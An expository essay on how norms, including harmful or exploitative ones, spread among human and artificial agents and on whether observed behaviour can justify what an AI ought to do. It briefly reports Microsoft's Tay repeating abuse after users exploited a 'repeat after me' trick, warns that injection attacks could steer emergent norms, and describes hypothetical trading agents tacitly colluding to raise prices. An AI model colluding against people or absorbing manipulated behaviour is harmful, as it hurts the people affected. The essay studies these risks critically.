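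Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled punishment in groups in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They concluded that punishment can stabilise any norm if it is severe enough, whether or not the norm benefits the group.

Somebody still has to punish defectors, which takes effort and may provoke retaliation. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good, so others can cooperate but leave the punishing to them. According to the 1992 model, punishment may spread at first if the punisher's private benefit outweighs the effort and risk, but only to a modest level. People nevertheless punish non-cooperators even in one-off encounters, which *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) describes as an evolutionary puzzle. A group can reduce the problem by also punishing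 members who fail to punish, but this too works for any norm, including harmful ones.

Human groups have some protection against bad norms because punishers are hard to find. Groups of artificial agents may lack this protection because their designers can reward punishment, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with a bonus for punishing in line with the group. Tribute needs even less support, since an agent that punishes C by taking its berries can then eat them.

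In a laboratory experiment in Melbourne, students used punishment to support a harmful norm. They played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 30 units of money and could pay up to 20 into a common fund. In the harmful version of the game, each unit paid in returned 0.2 units to each player, so the group got back only 0.8 units. Each player earned more by paying nothing, whatever the others paid, and the group did best if nobody paid. In some groups, players could also punish each other by spending 1 unit to take 3 units from another player.

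Players contributed an average of 3.4 units per round if they could punish each other and 0.7 if they could not. They mostly punished those who contributed little. Each contributed unit destroyed 0.2 units, so over 20 rounds each player lost an average of 2.7 × 0.2 × 20 = 10.8 units through the extra contributions, not counting what the group spent on punishing and lost by being punished.

In a second experiment, 115 other participants read the instructions and judged how appropriate each level of contribution was. They earned more for picking the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought the group believed. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Thirty participants had first seen records of earlier games with punishment, and those who saw more punishment tended to condemn zero contributions more strongly. This is a concern for anyone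 building agents that learn norms from sanctions, because punishment appears to change what people think a norm requires, even when the norm is harmful.

The harmful norm was fairly weak, at 3.4 units out of a maximum of 20. Players may also have brought a habit of generosity from everyday life, where it usually helps. The losses fell on people who all had the same role and options, so the norm was wasteful rather than exploitative. An experiment on tribute would need to give some players power over others.

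### Arbitrary rules in learning agents

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied punishment among learning agents. Their agents forage for berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, it absorbs food less well, and every further berry gives it only 1 point. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so it has trouble working out which one caused this.

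A taboo can spare the agents this search. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour, which marks it as a violator to the others. They can then fire a punishing beam, which makes the user lose 20 points and the target 35. The user also receives 35 points if the target is marked, for a net gain of 15, but gets no reward for hitting an unmarked agent. An agent that is sure of its aim therefore gains on average from firing only if the probability that its target is marked exceeds 20/35, or about 57%.

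Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with an additional taboo on a harmless berry. The taboo on the poisonous berry benefited the agents. Adding the taboo on the harmless berry helped them learn to punish violations and comply with taboos faster and more reliably, and improved outcomes in the middle stages of training. The proposed explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more chances to learn to recognise a mark, aim the beam and connect punishment with what they ate.

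Until an agent has learned the poison's effect, it cannot tell the useful taboo from the pointless one. It can lose 35 points for violating either, and it earns 15 for punishing a violation of either. It could not tell an exploitative taboo apart either, because the same scoring would reward agents for enforcing it. For example, tall agents might have a taboo against eating berries from the ground, which are the only ones short agents can reach. Köster and colleagues did not test such a taboo, and their agents did not copy norms from each other, because the environment decided what was taboo and marked the violators. The experiment shows that learning agents can come to enforce a rule with no merit of its own, but it does not show such a rule spreading.

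*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) gives another reason why arbitrary, or "silly", rules can be useful. Agents need to know whether their group still enforces its important rules, but they may rarely see those rules tested. If someone tries to steal a berry once a month, a newcomer could wait weeks to find out whether the village punishes theft. A rule about which bush to pick first comes up every day, and the group's reaction to a violation shows whether it still enforces its rules. The paper proves that groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs, provided that following those rules doesn't itself reduce payoffs. Throwing a berry into the river every day would also reveal who follows the rules, but it would use up a third of the harvest.

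A designer should be careful about telling agents to ignore every norm that looks pointless. Köster and colleagues mention that some Latin American groups customarily add ash to the pot when cooking maize. People who do this generally explain it as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. A newcomer that copied the custom would be protected without understanding why, whereas one that demanded a reason first might get none and leave out the ash.

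### Populations of language models

The majority-copying formula does not depend on the content of a norm, but training can bias agents built on language models towards some options over others. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a game. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents choose a letter from the same list. Each gains 100 points if their choices match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent can see its last five interactions, but the prompt does not tell it that it belongs to a larger population.

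In populations of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from, all the agents ended up using the same letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened within about 15 rounds. It took longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Each agent was only trying to match its current partner, not to create a group-wide convention.

Some letters won much more often than others, even though all were equally good. This was partly due to individual bias. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they mostly picked A from the start, and the population settled on A. But some letters also won more often when agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M on the list, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, yet their populations still tended to settle on M.

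The bias came from how the agents responded to past interactions. After a successful first interaction, an agent almost always kept its letter, and after a failure it almost always switched. The difference between the letters appeared at the third interaction. An agent that had failed twice and had just seen its partner play M chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped, which had just seen Q, chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the possible histories, the share choosing M rose to 56%. If the agents followed the simple majority-copying rule from there, M would reach 96% after six more rounds.

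Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and conclude that developers need to test language models in groups as well as alone. A developer who tested a single agent would have found no preference between Q and M. The same could be true of a choice between sharing and tribute, but the experiment did not test this, because the letters affected no one's welfare beyond the points for matching. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying norms about gender, race and other social categories next. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may behave differently, especially since the bias already varied between models.

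They also tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established convention. They took a population that had long used one letter and added agents that always played the other, regardless of the outcome. The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole population varied widely. It was 2% in one case with Llama 3, a single agent in a population of 48, and 67%, a majority, in another case with Llama 2. A letter that the population favoured was harder to overturn than one it did not. Llama 3.1 populations even abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%, and estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%.

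The majority-copying model shows how a small committed group can have such a large effect. Suppose a share r of the population never follows norm X, while everyone else continues to copy the majority of three. The share that follows X then changes from p to

(1 − r) × p²(3 − 2p)

X can hold steady above zero only if (1 − r)(3p − 2p²) = 1. Since 3p − 2p² is at most 9/8, at p = 3/4, the equation has no solution if r is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. X then dies out, even if everyone else follows it at the start. If r is 10%, X can survive at about 83%, but only if it starts above 67%.

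A little over 11% of agents could end a norm of tribute by refusing to take part, whatever the others do, and the same share could end a norm of sharing by insisting on tribute. This figure depends on the simplified copying rule, and real punishment might force the refusers to give in. Even so, it suggests that a population could end a harmful norm without every agent judging norms by an ethical standard. An attacker might also exploit the influence of a small group. Ashery and colleagues warn that injection attacks, which slip malicious instructions into the text that agents read, could influence which norms emerge.

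Some agents that talk to each other check a norm before adopting it, rather than simply matching a partner's choice. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, an agent that picks up a possible norm from a conversation or observation checks that the norm matches what it heard or saw, that it does not already hold the norm, that it has correctly classified the norm as describing what people do or what they ought to do, and that the norm does not conflict with any it already holds. The agent does not check who would gain or lose. Suppose A tells C that short agents ought to hand over a berry when asked. The suggestion matches the conversation, is new to C, clearly concerns what agents ought to do, and contradicts none of C's existing norms, so C can adopt it. If B later tells C that nobody should take another's food, this better norm fails the last check because it conflicts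 with the one C adopted from A.

The agents have some protection because they also rate the importance of each norm from 1 to 100, and a language model trained on human writing may classify tribute as unfair when it generates or rates the norm. But any such classification would come from the model's training, since the four tests do not require it. The experiments also involved fairly sensible norms. In one case, a smoker gradually accepted a ban on smoking indoors and later reminded another agent to respect it. This shows that agents can persuade each other to change their behaviour, but not whether a few determined agents could persuade the rest to accept an exploitative norm.

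### How close the evidence comes

Among these experiments with artificial agents, the closest example of a harmful norm spreading by copying is the groups that settled on blue berries in the work of Vinitsky and colleagues. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, so a berry from an all-red or all-green field is worth 1.5 times the ordinary reward on average, while one from an all-blue field is worth only the ordinary reward. In groups where blue had become very common, the colours later drifted slightly, perhaps because no agent preferred blue. If so, this suggests that a norm nobody likes is somewhat less stable, but the drift was small.

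A blue field is a poor outcome but not an exploitative one, because every agent gets the same reward per berry. Since single-colour fields grow faster, a blue field may still be better than no agreement at all. Vinitsky and colleagues consider deeply unfair norms possible but do not demonstrate one. Similarly, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a scenario in social welfare in which interacting agents develop "implicit social scoring", but the scenario is hypothetical and is not evidence of how likely this is.

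These studies show that arbitrary norms can spread and that agents will enforce rules with no merit, but none shows an exploitative norm such as tribute spreading through a population of artificial agents by copying. An exploitative norm could plausibly spread too, since the mechanisms do not depend on fairness, but its victims would have a reason to resist it, unlike agents choosing between letters. There is more direct evidence that artificial agents can pick up bad behaviour from people, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did with abusive language in 2016.

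### When copying does no harm

Copying is safe when everyone affected wants the same thing. If all robots in a warehouse need to avoid collisions and it makes no difference which side they keep to, a newcomer can follow the majority without checking whether the rule is fair. Everyone affected includes people outside the group. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a scenario in which trading agents in an energy market tacitly collude. If the sellers' programs all gain from high prices, they may not conflict with each other, but households pay more. A designer who looked only at the agents' rewards would conclude that the norm was harmless.

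When interests differ, the agents who gain from a norm can take more from those who lose if the losers cannot easily leave. Suppose that C picks two berries a day in the village and needs one to survive, but could live alone outside. If it could also pick two a day outside, any tribute would give it a reason to leave. If it could pick only one and a half, the tall agents could take up to half a berry a day before C would do better alone. If nothing grew outside, they could take a whole berry, the most C can give up without starving.

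Being able to leave therefore limits exploitation, and a better alternative limits it more. Many artificial agents have no alternative. The agents in Ashery and colleagues' study could not refuse a partner, and a delivery robot cannot leave its employer's warehouse even if the other robots keep blocking its way. Its owner could withdraw it, but only after noticing the problem.

Agents that cannot leave may still be able to object, but an objection helps only if the learner takes it into account. C might complain every day and still hand over its berry. A learner that records only actions would see perfect compliance and become more confident in the norm. It would need to record complaints separately, and the designer would have to decide how much weight to give them. C must also be able to complain safely, because if the village punishes complaints, C will soon stop making them and its silence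 will look like consent.

Copying can also be safe when the agents or people being imitated behave well, as Guo and colleagues assume of the experts who teach their robot waiter. The learner can then pick up behaviour that nobody has managed to write down as a rule. But a designer cannot identify good teachers just by checking how common their behaviour is. In the tribute village, a designer might choose A and B as the experts on berries because they are the best fed, and this would train E to take food from C and D.

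## Can observed behaviour show what agents ought to do?

Suppose E has watched the tribute village for a year. It can predict when A will reach for a berry, whether C will yield, and what happens to C if it refuses. E could predict all this without knowing whether it ought to take berries from C, and another year of watching would not obviously help it find out. Woodgate and colleagues' main complaint about descriptive methods, which are based on preferences or existing behaviour, is that they define what is ethical by describing how things are, and so may derive an "ought" from an "is".

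### From "is" to "ought"

The complaint goes back to David Hume's *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, an eighteenth-century passage that closes a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume noticed that writers on morality habitually begin with statements about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then switch without comment to "ought" and "ought not". He objected that "ought" expresses a new relation, so a writer who deduces it from statements of fact has to explain how. Hume found it hard to conceive how anyone could.

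*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) applied this argument to AI, using a formulation from Singer's *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (2015): "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." The conclusion of a valid argument cannot be false if the premises are true, so it cannot add information that the premises lack. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's example of a bad argument is "Few people tell the truth, so not telling the truth is ethical." The premise may be true, but it does not support the conclusion. The same applies to "Everyone in the village takes or pays tribute, so E ought to take it."

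The word "relevantly" is there to exclude a kind of counterexample that the logician A. N. Prior discovered. From "A took a berry", logic permits the conclusion "A took a berry or A ought to apologise", since an "or" sentence is true whenever either half is. The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks. Singer accepts that Prior refuted the simplest version of the gap but, as Magnus and Mandle report, answers that such conclusions make no substantive normative claim. Kim and colleagues respond similarly by requiring the premises to ground the conclusion. If a conclusion is normative and rests only on the premises, at least one premise must be normative too. "A took a berry" does not support the part about apologising, so it does not ground Prior's conclusion. According to Magnus and Mandle, philosophers still disagree about the gap. Some find it obvious, some think the counterexamples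 refute it, and others believe they can prove a refined version.

Kim and colleagues call the error of inferring "ought" from "is" the "naturalistic fallacy". G. E. Moore coined that term in 1903 for a related but different error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains, Moore held that nobody can define "good" in non-moral terms. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the question stays open whatever natural property replaces "pleasant". PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* separates three claims that people have attacked under this name: that non-moral terms can define moral concepts, that moral properties are identical to natural ones, and that moral conclusions follow from non-moral premises. Hume's argument concerns only the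 third claim.

Hume's and Moore's arguments both apply when someone tries to derive an "ought" from an "is" by definition. If "right" meant "common in the village", E could infer that tribute is right just by counting. Moore would reply that a villager can agree that tribute is common and still ask, without confusion, whether it is right. His critics point out that "water" and "H2O" are different concepts but the same substance, so goodness could be a natural property even if the question sounds open. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but even if the critics are right, we would still have to find out which natural property goodness is, and counting how many agents take tribute would not reveal that. The argument against copying therefore does not depend on Moore's.

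### Tay, the wheelchair and two kinds of alignment

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways of aligning a machine with human values. Mimetic alignment imitates what people do, prefer, say or answer in surveys. Anchored alignment ties the machine's behaviour to intrinsic values, such as honesty, fairness and health, which are worth having for their own sake. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as lying to an armed madman who asks where your spouse is. Kim and colleagues call an anchored system hybrid if it also partly imitates people.

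Kim and colleagues illustrate mimetic alignment with Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it. Some sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply with similar ones, and Microsoft quickly shut it down. Kim and colleagues think the case epitomises the danger of inferring what an agent should do from what people do.

Tay shows that a machine can learn abuse by imitation, but it is a poor example of a machine learning prevailing norms. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users, who found a vulnerability within 24 hours despite the company's filtering and stress tests. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that the attackers had asked Tay to "repeat after me", which made it repeat a phrase and also learn it. If so, Tay copied a few people who had set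 out to corrupt it. Kim and colleagues mention another case that fits their argument better. Amazon tried to build a program to find talented applicants from their CVs, but its data came mostly from men and its predictions favoured men. The program had learned from the company's ordinary records, without any attack.

Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned norms by watching pedestrians. The pedestrians kept to the right, so the wheelchair did too. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) suggest that on a crowded New York street, the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled its way through. They classify the wheelchair as hybrid because its designers provided a setting in which people behaved well. They add that the designers applied the ethical principle when they selected the training data. The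 wheelchair itself could not tell considerate pedestrians from rude ones.

This classification generously credits the designers with applying a principle, when a team that tests its robot in a quiet corridor may get polite pedestrians by luck. The example also combines two kinds of norm. Keeping right is an arbitrary convention, so the wheelchair should keep to whichever side pedestrians there use. Jostling people affects their safety and comfort, so the wheelchair should avoid it even where everyone does it. A learner that only imitates has no basis for treating the two norms differently.

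### Can a bridge premise close the gap?

A defender of copying can supply the missing normative premise:

1. The village practises tribute.
2. Agents ought to follow the norms of their village.
3. Therefore, E ought to practise tribute.

This argument is valid because its second premise contains an "ought". For AI in general, the premise might be "machines ought to have our values". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accept in all three of their papers that such a premise makes the argument formally valid, but they give a different reply in each.

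In 2018, Kim and colleagues objected to the premise that observed behaviour shows what agents ought to do. They argued that most people cheat a little, so machines that imitated them would do harm. They also called the premise self-defeating, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in each other. In 2019, Kim and colleagues called it "unacceptable on its face", since some societies have practised and condoned slavery. Designers could keep bad behaviour out of the training data, but the machine's norms would then depend on the designers' own principles, which they would have to state and justify. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson asked what facts could justify the premise, and argued that appealing to such facts raises the original problem again at a deeper level.

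The objection in the 2021 reply applies equally to every ethical principle, including those that Kim and colleagues prefer. If we must reject the premise "machines ought to have our values" because facts alone cannot justify it, we must also reject "make the worst-off as well off as possible" for the same reason.

The earlier replies are better because they give moral reasons for rejecting this particular premise. In the village, premise 2 supports whichever norm is in place, whether sharing or tribute. Anyone who is sure that E should not take C's food must therefore reject premise 2, at least as a general rule. The point about cheating is weaker than the one about slavery. People who cheat often believe that cheating is wrong, so a defender could switch to "machines ought to follow the values that people endorse". Slavery is still an objection to that version, because many people did endorse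 it. The defender could then appeal to the values that people would endorse if they were well informed and impartial. This is much more plausible, but "impartial" is itself an ethical standard, and nobody can work out which values are impartial from observed behaviour.

Voting has the same problem. The Moral Machine website collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about driverless cars, and one group of researchers proposed a way to combine them into decisions. Kim and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning with the bridge premise that the option with the most points is the right one. Their counterexample is Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. The website's scenarios left out race and ethnicity, which kept one obvious prejudice out of the results. But Kim and colleagues observe that leaving them out was an ethical choice. It made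 the data reflect people's attitudes less accurately and left their other preferences unexamined.

Much of AI development still relies on a bridge premise about preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the dominant technical approach as turning people's preferences into data, on the assumption that preferences adequately represent their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that preferences derive from values and reasons. C, for instance, may prefer handing over a berry to being beaten, and a record of its choices would show a steady preference for giving tribute. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) lists other things that the same recorded choice between two options might express, including a deep commitment, a whim, conformity and a misunderstanding.

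### Do norm-learning papers commit the fallacy?

Only someone who draws a normative conclusion can commit the is–ought fallacy. Neither Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan nor Vinitsky and colleagues do so, because they draw conclusions about what agents do and don't claim that the norms their agents learn are good. Kim and colleagues likewise accept that building a model on the Moral Machine data involves no fallacy if the model only summarises a culture's preferences.

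The criticism applies more to Tzeng, because she claims that aligning AI with social values enables it to make ethical decisions. It applies partly to Guo and colleagues, because they compare the experts to well-behaved adults, which suggests that the norms are worth learning.

Woodgate and colleagues also make the weaker claim that agents which learn from existing behaviour without evaluating it risk perpetuating unethical norms. This prediction could be true even if no researcher has ever confused "is" with "ought", because an agent that complies with the tribute norm takes C's berry whatever its designers have written about ethics. Whoever deploys such an agent has decided that it should comply, and that decision needs a justification which the learning method cannot provide.

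### Principles that depend on facts

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker want machines to take account of what people do. In their hybrid method, an ethical principle states a condition that an action must meet, and observation shows whether the action meets it. Similarly, people cannot apply "Do not kill" without knowing which actions would kill someone.

The main example is the generalisation principle, which derives from Kant's ethics. A person who thinks that certain reasons justify an action must, to be consistent, accept that the same reasons justify it for anyone else. They must therefore be able to believe that their reasons would still hold if everyone who had those reasons acted on them.

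For example, a shopper sees watches on open display and plans to steal one. The shopper has two reasons: they would like to have an item on display, and they can get away with taking it. But if everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would install security measures and the shopper could no longer get away with it. The plan fails the test because general adoption would remove one of the reasons for it. Kim and colleagues write the test as

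◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

| Symbol | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|
| C(a) | The shopper, a, wants an item on display and can get away with taking it |
| A(a) | The shopper steals the item |
| C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) | Person x treats those reasons as justifying theft |
| ∀x | This holds for every person x |
| P | It is physically possible that |
| ◇ₐ | The shopper can rationally believe that |

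The shopper must be able to believe rationally that it is physically possible for everyone to treat these reasons as justifying theft while the reasons still apply to the shopper and the shopper steals. No rational shopper could believe this, so the theft is unethical. The requirement comes from ethics, but how shops respond to theft is a fact that researchers could investigate by asking shop owners.

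The same test applies to an ambulance service whose drivers use the siren whenever it would save time, even when there is no emergency. If every ambulance did this, other drivers might learn to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. A survey of drivers would help settle the matter here too.

The test needs an explicit statement of the agent's reasons, in the most general form that the agent thinks justifies the action. Otherwise a thief could try to pass by giving very specific reasons, such as wanting this particular watch. A neural network trained by trial and error provides no such statement. Kim and colleagues therefore want the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions to consist of if–then rules, although they suggest researchers could also extract approximate rules from a trained network.

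### How local custom changes what is right

In some places, drivers consider it wrong to enter a busy road from a side street without waiting for a gap. In others, drivers on the main road expect this and make room. Kim and colleagues test both cases by the utilitarian principle, which requires an action to produce at least as much expected well-being as any other permissible action. Pushing in may cause an accident where nobody expects it, so waiting is better there.

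This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on custom. Suppose pushing in saves 30 seconds overall, and an accident is as bad as losing 1,000 hours, or 3.6 million seconds.

| | Drivers make room | Drivers do not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected cost of an accident | 0.36 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Net effect of pushing in | about +30 seconds | −330 seconds |

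The same principle allows drivers in the first city to push in, but not drivers in the second. Popular opinion matters here as evidence of how other drivers will react. If all the drivers in the second city approved of pushing in but were no better at making room, pushing in would still be wrong there.

The observations must also be of the right kind of agent. Kim and colleagues note that people may expect machines to follow different norms from humans. Suppose drivers make room when another human pushes in, but expect a driverless car to wait. A driverless car that learned to push in by watching human drivers would then surprise them.

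In their 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues also apply the generalisation test to merging. Pushing in passes where it is accepted, because drivers there already do it generally and the traffic still flows. Tribute passes for the same reason, which is a problem they do not discuss. A wants another berry and knows that a short agent will hand one over. All the tall agents already act on these reasons, and the short agents still hand over their berries.

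The generalisation principle rules out relying on others not to do the same, but tribute involves no such free-riding. Kim and colleagues do not claim that this principle is sufficient by itself, and they add a principle of autonomy, which forbids interfering with other agents' ethical plans without their informed or implied consent. They suggest that drivers implicitly consent to local customs when they choose to drive. C, however, yields because it expects punishment, and if it has nowhere else to live, its presence in the village is hardly consent either. The autonomy principle therefore gives a reason to reject tribute, provided that compliance does not always count as consent.

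### Three arguments for taking existing norms seriously

Some conventions seem to create real obligations. Pushing in front at a counter is wrong once people are queueing, but it would not be wrong if nobody had formed a queue. The philosopher John Searle went further in 1964, with one of the counterexamples that Magnus and Mandle mention. He argued step by step from the fact that a man had said "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars" to the conclusion that the man ought to pay. Critics reply that the argument also needs the premise that people ought to keep their promises, but Searle thought that this was part of what a promise is.

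Suppose that the tall agents threaten C until it promises them a berry a day. C now has an obligation under the village's rules for promises, but whether it really ought to hand over the berries still seems an open question. Searle's argument may therefore show only which obligation the village recognises. The hybrid method can explain the ordinary cases without his stronger claim. Queue-jumping is wrong because it takes unfair advantage of people who are waiting. The custom of queueing determines what counts as taking advantage, so a robot has to observe the custom to know where to stand.

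Long-lived norms may also reflect knowledge that no designer has, like the custom of cooking maize with ash, which prevents pellagra. Kim and colleagues reply that a norm is not a valid ethical principle just because it evolved. That is correct, but a norm's survival could still be evidence that it does some good. The strength of that evidence depends on which norms tend to die out.

Suppose a society starts with 100 useful norms, 100 wasteful ones and 100 exploitative ones. Each generation drops half of the wasteful norms, because everyone gains by dropping them, but only a tenth of the useful ones. It also drops only a tenth of the exploitative ones, because the agents who profit defend them. After five generations, about 59 useful, 3 wasteful and 59 exploitative norms remain. An old norm is then very unlikely to be wasteful, but the share of exploitative norms has risen from a third to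 almost half. Age would be better evidence in a norm's favour if exploitative norms collapsed quickly, for instance because their victims could leave. Even then, an old custom mostly reflects knowledge of facts, such as what prevents a disease, and someone still has to judge that preventing the disease is worth the effort.

The most serious argument is that principles rest on human judgement too. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker want to derive their principles from the logic of action because moral intuitions are unreliable, and they cite studies in which irrelevant details swayed professional ethicists as much as lay people. But they say that they do not try to defend their chosen principles in the paper. Their objections to the bridge premise also depend on judgements about cases. They expect readers to agree that slavery and the Pennsylvania vote were wrong, and so to reject any principle that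 would have approved of them.

This is a common way of reasoning in ethics, and John Rawls called its goal reflective equilibrium. A person compares general principles with considered judgements about particular cases, revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the two fit together. For example, the villagers might adopt maximin and then discover that D has an illness that berries can relieve only slightly, however many D gets. Maximin could then require them to give D almost everything for a tiny improvement. They could accept this or amend the principle.

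Reflective equilibrium starts from judgements that are already normative, such as "slavery is wrong", so it does not try to cross the is–ought gap. A survey, by contrast, can establish only that most people believe slavery is wrong. But the starting judgements may themselves be mistaken. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that without a theory of how to reason about values, there is no general way to check an AI system's ethical reasoning except by comparing it with human judgements, which are often fallible. Spizzirri similarly argues that even if moral realism is true and objective moral facts exist, designers would still need some way to tell whether they had found them.

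Principle-based methods therefore still depend on human judgement, and they differ less sharply from descriptive methods than talk of a logical fallacy suggests. Their advantage is that somebody has to state the principle, so other people can look for cases where it gives the wrong answer and argue for a change. A learner that adopts whatever the majority does has no step at which anyone could raise such an objection.

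### When a model learns a principle from examples

Spizzirri argues that the gap between observed behaviour and what agents ought to do can return even after designers have chosen a principle. His example is Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, and is then trained on the revisions. The principles are normative, but the training data only records which revisions count as compliant. Spizzirri concludes that the model learns "the surface grammar of compliance", not what the principles mean.

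This argument confuses two problems. The first is Hume's question of whether the designers can justify what they ask of the model. They can appeal to the principle as their normative premise, even after turning it into examples. The second is whether the model has learned the intended principle. Spizzirri has a point here, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.

Suppose that designers train E on a thousand examples chosen by maximin, and that in every one of them the worst-off agent is short. E could learn to help the worst-off agent or to help short agents. Both rules fit all the examples, so if E learned the wrong one, the mistake would not show until a tall agent fell ill and became the worst-off. A designer could test for the mistake with such a case, but would have to think of it first. Spizzirri expects the problem to grow as systems become more capable and meet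 situations unlike those in their training. Writing the principle into the program as a calculation avoids part of the problem, because E does not have to infer the principle from examples, but E may still have to learn by trial and error which actions satisfy it.

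## How can an ethical principle be stated so that a machine can compare norms?

People can use judgement to follow an instruction such as "make the worst-off as well off as possible", but a program needs explicit rules for what to measure, whom to include and how to turn the measurements into a decision. One solution is to predict how well off each member of the group would be under each norm, reduce these figures to a single score per norm, and choose the norm with the best score.

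Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, write three principles in this form. They adapt a function by Derek Leben, who works on fairness in machine learning, which gives each member i a level of well-being uᵢ that depends on how resources are distributed. If μ is the group's average well-being, the scores are:

- Utilitarian: Σ uᵢ, the sum of everyone's well-being (higher is better)
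- Maximin: min uᵢ, the well-being of the worst-off member (higher is better)
- Egalitarian: Σ |uᵢ − μ|, the sum of everyone's distance from the average (lower is better)

Woodgate and Ajmeri use the scores to judge single actions by comparing the group before and after an agent acts. The same formulas can rank norms if someone first works out what each norm would lead to.

### Three norms for the berry village

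The four agents of the berry village have more unequal harvests than before. In a week, A gathers 12 berries, B gathers 10, C gathers 8 and D gathers 2. The figures are invented, and one berry counts as one unit of well-being for now.

The village is choosing between three norms. Under "keep what you gather", nobody shares. Under "give to anyone below 5", the other three agents bring D up to 5 berries, but giving takes time, so the village gathers 3 fewer. Under "pool everything", the agents divide the harvest equally. Each agent then keeps only a quarter of each extra berry it picks, so they work less and the harvest falls to 18.

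| Norm | A | B | C | D | Sum | Minimum | Distance from equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what you gather | 12 | 10 | 8 | 2 | **32** | 2 | 12 |
| Give to anyone below 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 29 | **5** | 5 |
| Pool everything | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 4.5 | **0** |

The last column uses the agents' distances from the average. Under the giving norm, the average is 29/4 = 7.25, and the distances are 1.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5.

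The utilitarian principle selects keeping, maximin selects giving, and the egalitarian principle selects pooling. Their supporters could therefore agree on every number in the first four columns and still disagree about what the village should do.

### The sum

For the utilitarian formula, Woodgate and Ajmeri cite John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863), which takes the ultimate end to be a life as free as possible from pain and as rich as possible in enjoyment. The formula is cruder than Mill's view because it counts every unit of well-being equally, whereas Mill thought that some pleasures were better in kind than others.

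The sum also doesn't depend on who receives the berries. In the original village, sharing and tribute both leave twelve berries a day, so if berries measure well-being, the two norms tie. The best-known objection is that the norm with the highest sum may sacrifice a minority. Suppose A could get three units of well-being from D's last two berries. Taking them would leave the agents with 15, 10, 8 and 0, which raises the total from 32 to 33 but leaves D with nothing to eat. Utilitarians often reply that a hungry agent normally gains more from a berry than a well-fed one does, so taking D's food would usually lower the total. That makes the bad case less likely, but the principle still protects D only if taking the food would not raise the total.

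Scoring norms by their sums is a form of rule utilitarianism. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2024), a survey of how computer scientists have used ethical principles, describes this as finding the rule that would have the best consequences if all or most agents followed it. Act utilitarianism applies the sum to each action separately. If A is ill one day and needs a berry more than D does, A should still give it away under the giving norm, but should keep it under act utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian could add an exception for illness, but the survey notes that if agents may break a rule whenever doing so has better results, rule utilitarianism starts to look like act utilitarianism.

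### The minimum, and what Rawls proposed

Discussions of maximin usually cite the philosopher John Rawls. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, summarises his principle as giving priority to the least well-off in a society whose unequal distribution does not benefit everyone. Rawls's own difference principle, set out most fully in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is narrower. It permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. It applies to the "basic structure" of a society, its constitution and main economic and social institutions, because these shape people's prospects from birth. It also ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so a society may not trade these away to raise the incomes of the poor.

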